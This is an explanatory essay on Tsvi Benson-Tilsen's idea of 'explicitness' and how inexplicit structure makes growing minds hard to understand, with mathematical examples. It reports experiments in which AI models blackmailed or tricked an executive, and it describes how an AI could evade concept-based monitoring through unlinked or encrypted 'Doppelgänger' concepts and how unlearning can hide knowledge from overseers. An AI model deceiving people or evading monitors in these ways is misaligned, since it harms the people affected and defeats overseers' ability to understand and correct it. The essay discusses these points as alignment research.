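# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's "Explicitness" and making implicit understanding explicit in alignment research

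## The essay, its author and the problem behind it

"Explicitness" is an essay about how minds hold their ideas. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen completed it on 3 March 2023, while a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that worked on making advanced AI safe. Benson-Tilsen (2023) calls a piece of a mind, such as an idea or a skill, explicit when it is available to relate to the mind's other pieces wherever that would be suitable.

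The essay is about minds in general. Most of its examples come from mathematics, programming and everyday memory, and it contains almost nothing about AI or how to do research. Benson-Tilsen connected the idea to those subjects elsewhere. In "The fraught voyage of aligned novelty" (2023), which he finished eight days after this essay, he used it to explain why people would struggle to understand a mind that keeps growing. In "A hermeneutic net for agency" he proposed a way for researchers to improve their own concepts.

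### The author

Benson-Tilsen earned a degree in mathematics at the University of Chicago, then entered a doctoral program in logic at the University of California, Berkeley, from which he went on leave. He joined MIRI in June 2017, according to its *Our Team* page, and MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) lists him among four new full-time researchers. Another of the four was Sam Eisenstat, whom Benson-Tilsen thanks in "Explicitness" for related conversations. At MIRI, Benson-Tilsen worked on the foundations of rational agency, including logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical statements nobody has yet proved or refuted) and which ways of making decisions an agent would keep after reflecting on them.

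Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at MIRI, according to Mother Jones (2026), which puts his departure around mid-2024. At the end of June 2024, MIRI parted ways with its whole Agent Foundations team because Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had sponsored the team, doubted that such work would yield significant results in time. The announcement names only Scott Garrabrant "and others", so it is unclear whether Benson-Tilsen left with that group, though the dates fit. Late in 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which advocates editing the genes of human embryos. He hopes that more intelligent people could solve the problem he had worked on. On the funding site Manifund, he describes himself as "former AGI alignment at MIRI, now human intelligence enhancement".

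In his 2025 essay *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Benson-Tilsen gives as his credentials only that he tried to solve the hard problem "for about one decade" and mentored others with unknown success. He told Mother Jones that he had concluded he was not smart enough to solve it, and that he thinks nobody alive today is.

The essays first appeared on his blog, tsvibt, which he says contains most of his public writing. He then reposted many of them under the same name on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety.

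### A field without a paradigm

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. Benson-Tilsen writes mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can think and act across at least as wide a range of matters as a human can. He considers the design of such a system the technical core of alignment, and he sets aside governance, fundraising and everything else that is not about minds.

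He calls this problem "pre-paradigm". The historian Thomas Kuhn used the term for the stage of a science at which its practitioners do not yet share basic concepts, problems or methods. Benson-Tilsen uses it more strongly, to mean that nobody is anywhere near knowing how to look for a solution. His example is the question of what values are. He grants that researchers have discussed it, but he thinks that they have mostly missed what there is to investigate and that few have tried seriously.

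Alignment researchers work in two rather different ways. One is empirical and consists of experiments on existing models. In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, put leading models into simulations in which a company executive made a decision the model might oppose. According to Mother Jones, five of the models tried to blackmail or trick the executive in more than 75 percent of simulations, and occasionally a model left him trapped in a control room without enough oxygen. Researchers can learn from such a test how often particular systems misbehave in a particular setting, but not what it would mean for a model to want something or how a very different model would act. A commenter on the advice essay similarly wrote that Anthropic's research as a whole can demonstrate phenomena in current models, but that nobody there has a theory that would justify great confidence about future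 ones.

Conceptual work looks for the right ideas. One example is "Logical Induction" (2016), whose main author was Garrabrant and on which Benson-Tilsen collaborated before he joined MIRI. Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and no real reasoner does. The digit at the 10^100th decimal place of pi is mathematically determined, but nobody has computed it, and a sensible person would give each digit a probability of one in ten. "Logical Induction" provides a general method for assigning such probabilities. It treats them as market prices and requires that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits against them while risking only a limited amount. The result is a definition and proofs about it, reached without experiments on models.

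Benson-Tilsen does not think either kind of work is close to success. In a comment under the advice essay, he compared the task to reaching the moon starting from Ancient Greek technology. He likened most current alignment research to drawing nicer sketches of the moon by eye. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents that MIRI pursued, is more like mathematicians playing around and, over a very long time, building toward the calculus that a rocket builder will need. He still sees a use for the experiments, since some make the risks of AI easier for other people to see and so help slow its development. The ranking is a personal judgment, and he describes his view of what method would do better as "basically just a guess".

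Other researchers doubt that the field needs a new method. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 news article, describes two of them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work and expected current strategies to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming alignment research makes no further progress. The article itself argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Much of this disagreement seems to be about whether methods that work on today's systems will keep working on systems that have learned to think in new ways. Benson-Tilsen's essays from 2022 and 2023 are about what that kind of learning involves.

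### Minds, elements and structure

Benson-Tilsen laid the groundwork in *Structure, creativity, and novelty*, completed in June 2022. He starts from the claim that people want AGI in order to understand things they have not yet understood. He concedes that this could be false, since solving one large combinatorial problem, something like playing Go well, might be enough to secure humanity's future. A reader objected in the comments that people mainly want AGI to do things they can already do, only faster and more cheaply. If the reader is right, many useful systems could work with little new understanding, and the difficulties in the later essays would apply to fewer of them, though still to any system whose purpose is discovery.

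To discuss understanding in general, Benson-Tilsen uses the word "element" for anything that combines with other things to make up a mind, at any level of description. His nearly ninety examples include concepts, skills, memories, goals, emotions, algorithms, metaphors and grammar. "Structure" is the mass noun for the same thing, roughly as "money" is for coins. He doesn't define a mind beyond saying that it is made of elements, but he counts evolution and automated proof search as non-minds because, although they create new structures, they lack the context in which those structures would be fully themselves.

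The word "element" is so broad that a reader could object that it is empty, and Benson-Tilsen partly agrees. He writes that an element is not really a type of thing, and that a statement about elements may make sense for some of them and not for others. For example, a person can create a plan, but it is odd to say that anyone created a proposition if propositions exist independently of the people who think them. The word is an abbreviation, and any content in the essays must come from what they say about relations between elements.

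Mathematicians already have ways to measure structure, and the 2022 essay surveys several. Some measure how far one can compress a description of a thing. Others measure how powerful a language or computer one needs to define it, or how much one can prove from it. Benson-Tilsen admits that his survey favors topics with a well-developed theory. He says it leaves out when a mind has come to understand something, how an observer can tell, and what that understanding implies about what the mind can and will do. He links these questions to alignment because people have to understand what a mind understands in order to deal with it.

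"Novelty" is new structure, and "creativity" is the process by which a mind makes novelty for itself. A mind can also get novelty by copying, as most learners do, or encounter it without acquiring it, like someone who watches a car go fast but knows nothing about gears or how gases expand.

In January 2023 Benson-Tilsen slightly changed his definition of novelty in *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty*. A novel element was now structure that "wasn't already there in the mind fully explicitly". Under this definition, an idea that someone has used for years without noticing it can still be novel to that person when it becomes explicit. The definition depends on a notion of explicitness that he had not yet spelled out, and he wrote the essay on it less than two months later. His other posts of the period also express concern about unfamiliar minds. In "An anthropomorphic AI dilemma",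 a 2023 post on the tsvibt blog, he argues that human-level AI that works internally as humans do could advance very fast, because software is easy to scale up, while if it works differently, people's familiarity with human minds will not help them see what it is trying to do.

Benson-Tilsen warns that the January essay is "more like research notes than exposition", that context may be missing, and that his terms may change from one essay to the next, as "novelty" does. In a shorter note in "Explicitness", he writes that its two central ideas, explicitness and inexplicitness, "require more explication". His definitions are best read as working definitions that he expected to replace.

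### Four kinds of novelty

The January essay sorts novelty by how it fits into the mind that receives it. Benson-Tilsen's most useful analogy is a programmer extending a program.

Suppose the programmer adds a function, a named piece of code that does one job. The rest of the program can call it just as it calls the existing functions. This is an example of endosystemic novelty, in which a new element fits in with existing elements the way they fit in with each other. Most of what people call new ideas are of this kind.

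Now suppose the programmer rewrites the whole program in a different style. An object-oriented program groups data with the operations on it, while a functional program consists of functions that turn inputs into outputs. Switching between them means changing code almost everywhere. If the rewrite also reveals structure that the old style had hidden, it is diasystemic novelty, which consists of changes to many existing elements that add up to something coherent. A new, general habit of weighing evidence would be an example in a person.

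A programmer can also bring in a library, a body of ready-made code whose parts depend closely on one another and only loosely on the rest of the program. Benson-Tilsen calls this parasystemic novelty, especially when the programmer goes on to modify the library. Finally, the program can send requests to a separate system through a fixed interface and use the answers. This is ectosystemic novelty. The separate system stays outside the program and is even less integrated than a library, and no closely connected subsystem forms around it.

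He draws the same distinctions for languages and for species:

| Kind of novelty | In a language | In the history of a species |
|---|---|---|
| Endosystemic | A new word | A new genetic variant |
| Diasystemic | A grammatical innovation | The change from asexual to sexual reproduction |
| Parasystemic | Scientific jargon, or a new dialect | The splitting off of a new species |
| Ectosystemic | An encounter with a foreign language | An encounter with a virus |

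Benson-Tilsen says that the four terms name overlapping regions rather than strict categories, and one of his examples shows how hard the sorting can be. He doubts that the move from Newtonian to quantum mechanics is diasystemic, though people sometimes cite it as a change in a whole way of thinking. Most people who learn quantum mechanics keep their everyday physical intuitions and Newtonian mechanics and use each where it works, so for them quantum mechanics is closer to a library.

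He also describes the contrast between endosystemic and diasystemic novelty geometrically. In a space with one axis for each way the mind can already vary, endosystemic novelty is a step along one axis, and diasystemic novelty is a step that leans toward many axes at once. Diasystemic novelty could be easy to overlook because the change along each axis can be very small. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, a step of length 1 that leans equally toward every axis moves only 0.01 along each of them. Someone who inspected the axes one at a time would see hardly any change, even though the step is as long as the endosystemic one.

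The scheme also applies to AI designs. The researcher Eric Drexler has proposed getting general intelligence from many separate services, each with its own task. Benson-Tilsen describes the result as a mind made entirely of parasystemic novelty. In his view, making a neural network bigger does not itself count as novelty, though it can allow more novelty during training. He guesses that AI systems will reach diasystemic novelty mostly by accumulating endosystemic novelty through their own creativity, and less by reading about it. In a later post, *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, he links to the January essay to explain what he calls "deep change", which alters the elements an observer would have taken to be the mind's core.

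How a new element fits into a mind is separate from how explicit it is. Some people first meet functional programming as a clearly stated doctrine and then deliberately apply it to everything they write, so for them it is both diasystemic and explicit. The motions of locking one's own front door are neither diasystemic nor explicit. They fit in easily with a person's other skills, and one can adjust part of the sequence if the keys turn up in a different pocket, yet few people could describe them without first trying. Benson-Tilsen expects diasystemic novelty to be inexplicit more often than not. He suggests this may be because it is bigger, and because a mind notices it as little as a fish notices water.

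## What makes an idea explicit

The suitable relations in Benson-Tilsen's definition of explicitness can be of many kinds. A person can combine one idea with another, compare the two, adjust one to fit the other, or use the first idea to predict something. Benson-Tilsen also calls explicitness "out-foldedness", which suggests something like a fully unfolded map.

In ordinary English, an explicit idea is one that somebody has stated. Under Benson-Tilsen's definition, stating an idea is only one way to make it more available, and sometimes it barely helps. For example, a singer who has learned an aria by sound, in a language they don't speak, can sing every word but can't translate a line or answer a question about it.

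Explicitness is also relative to a mind. A theorem can be almost fully explicit for the mathematician who proved it and barely explicit for a student who has just copied it down. If a mind doesn't know something at all, Benson-Tilsen counts it as maximally inexplicit for that mind.

### How ideas gain explicitness

The most familiar way to make an idea explicit is to name it. Someone may have noticed that people finish bad meals because they paid for them, and separately that governments finish bad projects because they started them. Once the person has the term "sunk cost" for both, thinking about one can bring the other to mind. An analogy does more, because it matches the parts of two things and lets a person apply conclusions about one to the other.

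An index makes searches feasible that would otherwise take too long, though it adds nothing to what a book says about its subject, and the reader still has to look up the answer. Similarly, a spreadsheet that lists rents and floor areas side by side lets a tenant quickly work out which flat is cheapest per square metre and see which figures are missing. A drawing lets us use our visual system, which is good at picking out shapes and trends, to examine an idea.

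Programmers make code more explicit by separating concerns. Suppose an online shop's program has one function that calculates the price of an order and prints the receipt. If a programmer splits it into two functions, other parts of the program can calculate a price without printing anything, and anyone reading the code can see that the price doesn't depend on the printer.

Benson-Tilsen applies the idea even to genomes, which don't involve language. Some genes affect several traits, so a mutation that improves one trait may damage another. If separate genes evolve to control each trait, selection can change the traits independently, and Benson-Tilsen considers the genes more explicit than before.

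He also claims that these gains tend to come together, so an element that becomes available to one other element usually becomes available to several. If someone names an idea in order to talk about it, they can also look it up, write it down and ask whether it applies to a new case. He gives no data for this claim. But an element can also gain in one respect while losing in another, as his own password did.

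### How ideas lose explicitness

Benson-Tilsen finds it much easier to type his computer password than to say it aloud. When he made the password up, saying it was easier, but he learned to type it without thinking and then mostly forgot the characters.

A hasty patch can make code less explicit. Suppose the online shop starts selling abroad, and a programmer adds a "country" input to the price function and inserts a few lines about customs duty in the middle of it. Every part of the program that calculates a price must now supply a country, even for local orders. A reader can no longer easily tell that most of the function doesn't depend on the country, and the program can no longer use the old, simpler calculation by itself.

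A change in a person's whole way of thinking can do the same on a larger scale. Benson-Tilsen's example is someone who resolves to stop lying to themselves. This person may have relied on self-fulfilling prophecies to finish long tasks, such as an unjustified belief on Monday that the work would be done by Friday. That belief made Monday's plan and Thursday's effort fit together. After the resolution they no longer do, even though the person has forgotten nothing. Benson-Tilsen expects diasystemic novelty, which changes many elements at once, to have this effect often, at least for a while.

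### Possession and coherence

Explicitness is easy to confuse with possession and coherence. A mind possesses an element to the extent that it can do the tasks that the element makes possible in some mind. Coherence is the extent to which a mind's elements actually work together, while explicitness is only the possibility that they could.

The shop's program shows the difference. Splitting the price function did not change what the program did, so the program possessed the ideas in its code to the same degree as before. Those ideas became more explicit, however, because later changes were easier to make. Tests of what the program can do today would not detect this improvement. The customs patch made the program more coherent by letting it handle foreign orders, but it also made the program's parts harder to reuse and the program less explicit.

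Coherence can rise while explicitness falls. The patch created one new connection, which added a little explicitness because whatever actually happens must be possible. But it also blocked many connections that nobody was using yet, and these count toward explicitness, not coherence.

Benson-Tilsen compares possession to picking low-hanging fruit, since it covers the tasks that are fairly easy for a mind once it has the element. Full explicitness also covers tasks that would require changes to other elements, or that only come up in new situations. A human brain possesses the structure of neurons, in that it uses them for everything it does, but for most of history nobody could reason about neurons or deliberately alter them. He thinks possession would approach full explicitness in a mind that kept growing and could change all its elements as needed.

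### The axiom of choice

His most detailed historical example comes from mathematics. The axiom of choice states that for any collection of nonempty sets, there is a function that picks one member from each. Blass and Kulshreshtha (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to the Axiom of Choice*, explain it with Bertrand Russell's story about a rich man who owns infinitely many pairs of shoes and socks. To have his butler display one shoe from each pair, the man can ask for the left one. He can't give a rule like that for the socks, because the two in a pair are indistinguishable, but the axiom guarantees that a selection exists anyway.

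Mathematicians relied on the axiom of choice before anyone stated it. Haack (2016), reviewing Gregory Moore's history *Zermelo's Axiom of Choice*, lists the four steps that Moore identified. Mathematicians since Euclid had picked arbitrary elements from finitely many sets. Later they made infinitely many choices by a stated rule, and then by a rule that existed but that they didn't state, as Augustin-Louis Cauchy did in 1821. In 1871 Georg Cantor made infinitely many choices for which no rule was possible.

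Cantor was comparing two definitions of continuity. A function g is continuous at a point x if its values are as close to g(x) as one likes at all points close enough to x. It is sequentially continuous at x if, whenever a sequence of points converges to x, the values of g at those points converge to g(x). To show that sequential continuity implies continuity, suppose that g is not continuous at x. Then, for some fixed gap, there are points as close to x as one likes where the value of g is at least that far from g(x). For each positive whole number n, pick such a point within 1/n of x. These points converge to x but their values do not converge to g(x), so g isn't sequentially continuous either.

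Picking a point for each n requires infinitely many choices, and the proof gives no rule for making them. In the passage Benson-Tilsen quotes, Moore writes that Cantor did not realize that no rule was available. According to *Set Theory and the Analyst* (2018), Cantor did something similar in 1885 when he stated that the union of countably many countable sets is countable.

Ernst Zermelo stated the axiom of choice in 1904 because he needed it to prove that every set can be well-ordered, meaning that its members can be arranged so that every nonempty subset has a first member. The proof drew heavy criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice*, the French mathematicians René Baire, Émile Borel and Henri Lebesgue argued that a mathematical object exists only if someone can define it uniquely. Blass and Kulshreshtha point out that many of those who complained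 that the axiom gives no way to construct a choice had relied on it in their own work. They could hardly have rejected the assumption earlier, because they did not know they were making it.

Mathematicians could then study the axiom itself, including how much of it a given theorem needs. The theorem about continuity at a point requires only that one can choose from countably many nonempty sets of real numbers, which is much weaker than the full axiom, while the statement that every vector space has a basis is equivalent to the full axiom. Mathematicians could also look for strange consequences. In 1924, Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom to prove that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. They could also ask whether the axiom was safe to use. Kurt Gödel proved in the 1930s that adding it to the rest of standard set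 theory cannot introduce a contradiction unless one is already there, and in 1963 Paul Cohen proved that it does not follow from the rest. A later result concerns intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the axiom and a few mild assumptions together imply that principle in intuitionistic logic.

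Zermelo's statement made the axiom only partly explicit at first. Haack reports that most mathematicians were unaware of its significance between 1908 and 1918, partly because they did not know how many of their arguments used it. Wacław Sierpiński, Tarski and others in Warsaw worked this out over the next two decades. This slow progress fits Benson-Tilsen's view that explicitness comes in degrees.

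It is less clear that Zermelo uncovered something that was already in Cantor's mind. In the conclusion of his book, Moore (1982) describes the axiom as an attempt to state an implicit assumption explicitly. However, Cantor's proof needed only the weaker, countable version, which some of Zermelo's critics were willing to accept while rejecting the general axiom. *Making the Tacit Explicit* (2012) instead describes a person who states a hidden assumption as building an explanation for a particular audience that cannot follow an inference. On that account, Zermelo's axiom is partly his own creation. Benson-Tilsen's definition can accommodate this because it concerns what people can do with an idea, not where the idea came from, but the image of unfolding something fits the history less well.

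Benson-Tilsen also uses group theory as an example. Évariste Galois studied the permutations of a polynomial's roots that preserve the equations relating them, and Felix Klein studied the transformations that preserve the structure of a geometric space. Both were using groups, but each in the terms of his own subject. The general concept of a group shows what the two have in common. For example, the three roots of x³ − 2 have six such permutations, and an equilateral triangle has six symmetries. The permutations combine with one another in the same way as the symmetries, so anything a mathematician proves about how one set combines is also true of the other. Benson-Tilsen therefore thinks abstraction adds content rather than removing it.

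### Understanding a formula

People often say that they know a formula but don't really understand it. Benson-Tilsen says this of himself and the Lefschetz number, which is useful for finding out whether a transformation leaves any point where it was:

> L(f) = Σ (−1)^k · trace(f on H_k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here f is a continuous map from a space to itself, such as a rotation of a sphere's surface. H_k, the k-th homology, is a vector space that describes the k-dimensional features of the space. Roughly, H_0 describes its separate pieces, H_1 the loops that cannot shrink to a point, and H_2 the cavities it encloses. The map f acts on each of these vector spaces as a matrix, and the trace is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The Lefschetz fixed-point theorem says that, for spheres, circles and many other spaces, if L(f) is not zero, then f leaves at least one point fixed.

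A reader who has followed these definitions can state the formula but may still have little idea how to use it. Working through a rotation of the sphere helps. The surface is in one piece, which the rotation maps to itself, so the first trace is 1. Every loop can shrink to a point, so the second is 0. There is one cavity, and the rotation doesn't turn the surface inside out, so the third is 1. The Lefschetz number is therefore 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, and the two poles do stay fixed.

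A circle is also in one piece, and it has one loop, which a rotation maps to itself in the same direction. The result is 1 − 1 = 0, and a quarter turn moves every point. A full turn also gives 0 but leaves every point fixed, so we can't tell from a result of zero whether any point stays fixed. Reflecting the circle across a diameter reverses the loop, which makes its trace −1. The result is 1 − (−1) = 2, and the two ends of the diameter stay fixed.

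These calculations also lead to facts the reader may already know. Gradually undoing a rotation of the sphere doesn't change its Lefschetz number, so the rotation has the same number as the map that moves nothing. As the lecture notes *Simplicial homology* explain, that number is the Euler characteristic of the space. Counting on a cube gives the Euler characteristic of a sphere: 8 corners − 12 edges + 6 faces = 2. It follows that some place on Earth always has no horizontal wind, if wind varies continuously over the surface. Otherwise, moving every point a short way along the wind would leave no point fixed, yet the Lefschetz number of that small movement would still be 2.

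The formula has not changed, but the reader can now use it to predict fixed points, check an answer against a cube and prove a result about wind. Benson-Tilsen regards this kind of play as more explicitizing, like writing the formula down. He concludes that there is no separate "non-explicit understanding", only explicit understanding that is still incomplete. The example also somewhat supports his claim that gains in explicitness come together, since linking the formula to the Euler characteristic led directly to the result about wind.

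### Tacit knowledge and know-how

This conclusion conflicts with a common way of dividing knowledge. Kirsh writes in *Knowledge, Explicit vs Implicit* (2009) that scientists who study the mind call knowledge explicit if a person can bring it to consciousness and put it into words, and implicit if they cannot. Kirsh traces this idea to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that we usually "know more than we can say". By this definition, a cyclist's sense of balance is implicit and a memorized formula is explicit. For Benson-Tilsen, both are partly inexplicit, because each is available for some purposes and not for others.

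The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that skill is distinct from knowledge of facts. If acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first, then consulting that rule intelligently would require another rule, and so on without end. The argument works against the view that every skill rests on stated rules, which Benson-Tilsen doesn't hold. He would count an hour of practice as explicitizing, just as he would an hour of writing.

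Benson-Tilsen can also account for much of the ordinary distinction between implicit and explicit knowledge. Implicit knowledge in the ordinary sense, such as how to ride a bicycle, may be knowledge that a mind possesses without its being fully explicit. Explicit knowledge without understanding, such as a formula someone cannot apply, may be something that a mind has grasped but does not possess. He suggests that people can usually use an idea before they can state it as a formula, so anyone who has the formula usually understands it too. Being told a formula breaks this pattern, because another mind has done the earlier work.

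This is a good reply, but calling both cases "partly inexplicit" leaves out a difference that a teacher needs to know. A cyclist who can't describe how to balance needs help finding words, while someone who has only read a description needs to practice riding. Benson-Tilsen's account can distinguish the two only if one says which relations are available and which are missing, not just how explicit the knowledge is overall.

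### Carnap's explication

Benson-Tilsen counts the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method of explication as one kind of explicitizing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, the method replaces an unclear concept with a more exact one. The new concept should be exact, similar enough to the old one, and fruitful for further work. If it meets these criteria, it should also be simple.

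One of Carnap's examples fits Benson-Tilsen's account very well. Scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, but combining several obvious-looking statements about confirmation leads to the absurd result that everything confirms everything else. Carnap separated two meanings of "confirms", which is much like splitting the price function. Evidence may make a hypothesis probable, or it may make it more probable than before. A medical test that raises the probability of a disease from 1 percent to 10 percent confirms the disease in the second sense, but the patient is still probably healthy. The absurd result depends on mixing the two meanings, so it no longer follows once each has its own definition.

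Other cases fit less well, because explication can change a concept's clear applications. Biologists found it useful to stop counting whales as fish, but the narrower concept is less useful to someone who wants a word for everything that swims in the sea and looks roughly like a fish. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap answered that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language. Replacement is a difficulty for Benson-Tilsen because explicitizing is supposed to make the same element more available, and the new concept may be a different element that is available for different things. He could avoid this by keeping both concepts and recording how they relate. Carnap's method allows for this, since one concept can have several explications for different purposes.

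### Suitability and measurement

Benson-Tilsen's definition depends heavily on the word "suitable". If an idea fails to connect with another, one can always say that the connection would not have been suitable, so the failure doesn't count against the idea's explicitness. Without an independent standard of suitability, almost any idea could meet the definition.

His best reply comes from his definition of possession, which refers to the tasks that an element makes possible in some mind. On this reading, a connection is suitable if some mind could do something worthwhile with it. This works when people agree on the tasks. For example, we don't need a theory of suitability to see that a shop may want to calculate a price without printing a receipt. It works less well when the tasks are unknown or disputed, and full explicitness is supposed to cover tasks that nobody has met yet. Carnap's method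 has a similar limit, because we can't say which of two explications is better without first saying what they are for, and the explications themselves don't settle that.

Explicitness also seems hard to measure. Benson-Tilsen mentions "proportional explicitness", the share of a mind's elements that a given element is available to relate to. If an idea can relate to 200 of a mind's 1,000 other elements, it scores 0.2. But if those 200 are the only elements there is good reason for it to relate to, the idea is already fully explicit by his definition. Dividing by the number of suitable relations would correct this, but someone would then have to decide which relations are suitable. Elements would also be hard to count, because the term covers everything from memories to grammar and many elements overlap. Even the narrower question of when a mind represents a piece of information explicitly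 has no agreed answer. *Mental Explicitness* criticizes two basic approaches to it and proposes a third.

Many comparisons don't require a number, however. An element has clearly become more explicit if every relation that was possible before is still possible and some new ones are too. Splitting the price function meets this condition. The password doesn't, because its owner became better at typing it but worse at saying it, and the definition gives no way to weigh one against the other. Programmers could get a rough figure for code by counting the lines they have to change to reuse a function for a new task. Psychologists could count the hints a person needs to recall a memory. Benson-Tilsen proposes no such measures in "Explicitness", and each would measure availability for only one purpose.

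## Why a mind with inexplicit parts is hard to understand

In "The fraught voyage of aligned novelty", Benson-Tilsen considers a mind that keeps learning until it understands things no person does. He argues that people would struggle to tell what it was thinking or what effects it would have on the world. Inexplicitness is one of several reasons he gives.

Benson-Tilsen starts from the claim that new structure is usually inexplicit at first, even for the mind that gains it. A student who has just learned a proof technique can repeat the example but doesn't yet see which other problems it would solve. The claim is less convincing for endosystemic novelty such as a new word, which a speaker can use in sentences at once because the grammar is already there. Generators, his term for the parts of a mind that produce its other ideas, are like diasystemic novelty in that they tend to be especially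 inexplicit and to have broad consequences. He admits in "Explicitness" that he doesn't know why generators would be so inexplicit, and he suggests that they may not really exist.

He also claims that structure unavailable within a mind tends to be unavailable to an observer. In "Explicitness", he explains that gains in explicitness tend to occur together. An element that can relate to more things in its own mind usually gives another mind more to connect with as well. For example, programmers who name and separate the parts of a program for their own convenience also make it easier for a stranger to read. Benson-Tilsen grants that this may not hold if two minds come to think in languages that keep diverging.

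Finally, a mind is hard to understand because it keeps growing. Benson-Tilsen doesn't know how to fix a valve himself, but he can predict what a plumber will do because he knows that the plumber can fix a bad shutoff valve and can't soundproof a room. If the plumber then studies acoustics, the plumber's old knowledge of pipes might help to quiet a noisy wall. A customer who knew only what the plumber used to do with that knowledge could not have predicted this.

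Benson-Tilsen argues that engineers can know how to make a mind grow without knowing how it works. Evolution produced human brains, for example, but a biologist could understand natural selection very well and still know little about what people think.

### Gemini modeling

People usually understand one another without any theory of how minds work. In *Gemini modeling*, an essay from June 2022, Benson-Tilsen illustrates this with a story about Alice, who usually eats Cheerios in the morning. One day she comes downstairs and doesn't go to the cupboard. Then she sees green bananas on the counter and gets the cereal after all. We can work out that she thought the Cheerios had run out, and that she inferred from the unripe bananas that somebody had been shopping. We do this by taking up her beliefs ourselves and seeing what follows from them.

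To gemini model an element is to have a twin of it in one's own mind, in a context where the twin can work as fully and naturally as the original does. For example, our version of Alice's belief that there are Cheerios in the cupboard has the same logical consequences as hers. Our model of a tree isn't a twin, because a forester's estimate of the tree's weight doesn't press on the roots as the actual weight does. A commenter summarized gemini modeling as inserting a copy of another mind's element into the matching slot in one's own. Benson-Tilsen broadly agreed, but added that reproducing particular connections isn't enough, because the copy must be the same sort of thing as the original, so that both minds would reach the same place if they thought about it further.

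The method therefore fails when the two contexts differ. Suppose an online shop's price function calls a separate tax function. If a programmer raises the tax from 10 to 20 percent, a $100 order costs $120 instead of $110, even though nobody has changed the price function. If Alice had just read that the manufacturer was recalling Cheerios, her belief that there was a box in the cupboard might have led her to throw the box away. An observer who hadn't seen the news would be right about what she believed and still predict the wrong action.

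A growing mind keeps changing the context of its elements, even those that stay the same. Diasystemic novelty is the most disruptive because it affects so many elements. If the new context is inexplicit, observers may not notice the change and will go on trusting a twin that no longer matches. Benson-Tilsen concludes that people can usually presume gemini modeling works between humans, but not between a human and a mind that has grown far beyond human understanding.

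### Conceptual Doppelgängers

Suppose the overseers of an AI system want to know whenever its plans involve a coffee cup, so they find its concept of a coffee cup and monitor when the system uses it. In *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem*, from October 2022, Benson-Tilsen points out that the system could plan to move the cup as an object of a certain shape and density, without using that concept. The two ways of thinking about the cup would be conceptual Doppelgängers, because they serve overlapping purposes without being linked.

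People have Doppelgängers too. The morning star and the evening star were Doppelgängers for anyone who hadn't realized that they are the same object. A politician may have one idea of an issue for press conferences and another for making decisions, and a journalist who understood the first perfectly would not learn from it that the second existed.

Doppelgängers require inexplicitness. If a mind kept a good index of everything it used to think about coffee cups, an observer who found one entry could find the rest. Without an index, the observer has no sign that the search is unfinished. The missing link also keeps the observer from foreseeing what the mind may do later, since the mind might notice the overlap and develop a more powerful idea from it, as mathematicians did with group theory.

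An observer could look for a Doppelgänger, a second version of a known concept, by searching the mind for anything that carries much of the same information. Benson-Tilsen thinks this might expose a crude deception in which the mind displays fake thoughts that match its real ones piece by piece. The search would be harder if the Doppelgänger were partial, spread through other skills, encrypted, or rebuilt only when needed. He also expects that punishing a mind for thinking about a subject, or removing the part that does, would by default cause it to develop Doppelgängers.

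A related problem appears in AI models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, such as how to hack. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide this knowledge rather than remove it. This differs slightly from Benson-Tilsen's prediction, because the models kept the old knowledge instead of building a substitute. But an overseer who relied on the models' low test scores would make the same mistake as one who watched only a single concept.

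### What a mind cannot report

In "The fraught voyage", Benson-Tilsen imagines listening to set theorists talk about "HOD mice" and the "proper forcing axiom". An outsider can tell they are having thoughts, since they talk about objects, properties and proofs the way other people do. But the outsider can't check their reasoning or draw the important conclusions from it.

A listener who learned enough to check the set theorists' proofs still might not know the intuitions behind them. In "Explicitness", Benson-Tilsen notes that correct and surprising proofs are evidence of good intuitions but don't show what those intuitions are. He uses the term "dark matter" for structure like this, which is inexplicit but known from its effects. Sometimes a person can make it explicit, and he credits the philosopher Penelope Maddy with writing down some of the intuitions behind set theory. Where nobody has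 done this, important changes can go unnoticed. Benson-Tilsen says outsiders wouldn't notice if the set theorists invented a powerful new way of thinking that first appeared in their work on sets.

Asking the set theorists how they think only helps with the elements of their thinking that they can express, even if they answer honestly. Benson-Tilsen argues in "Explicitness" that a mind can choose to tell the truth or lie about a very explicit element, but that the intention to be truthful makes no difference for a very inexplicit one. A mind that notices it doesn't know how it reached a conclusion can still say so, which at least warns the listener. Benson-Tilsen adds that honesty in the full sense includes a tendency to make things more explicit.

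### Predicting a mind without understanding its parts

Observers can sometimes predict what a mind will achieve without understanding its elements. Benson-Tilsen's example is a simple program that plays perfect chess by searching a vast number of positions. Nobody could follow the search, but we know the program will win from any winning position and will have no other effects, unless its opponent is trying to cause some. We also can't foresee how Garry Kasparov will revise his view of a position, but we can guess that he will win. Benson-Tilsen says someone "comprehends" an element if they know it well enough to draw some conclusions that hold across a very wide range of future contexts.

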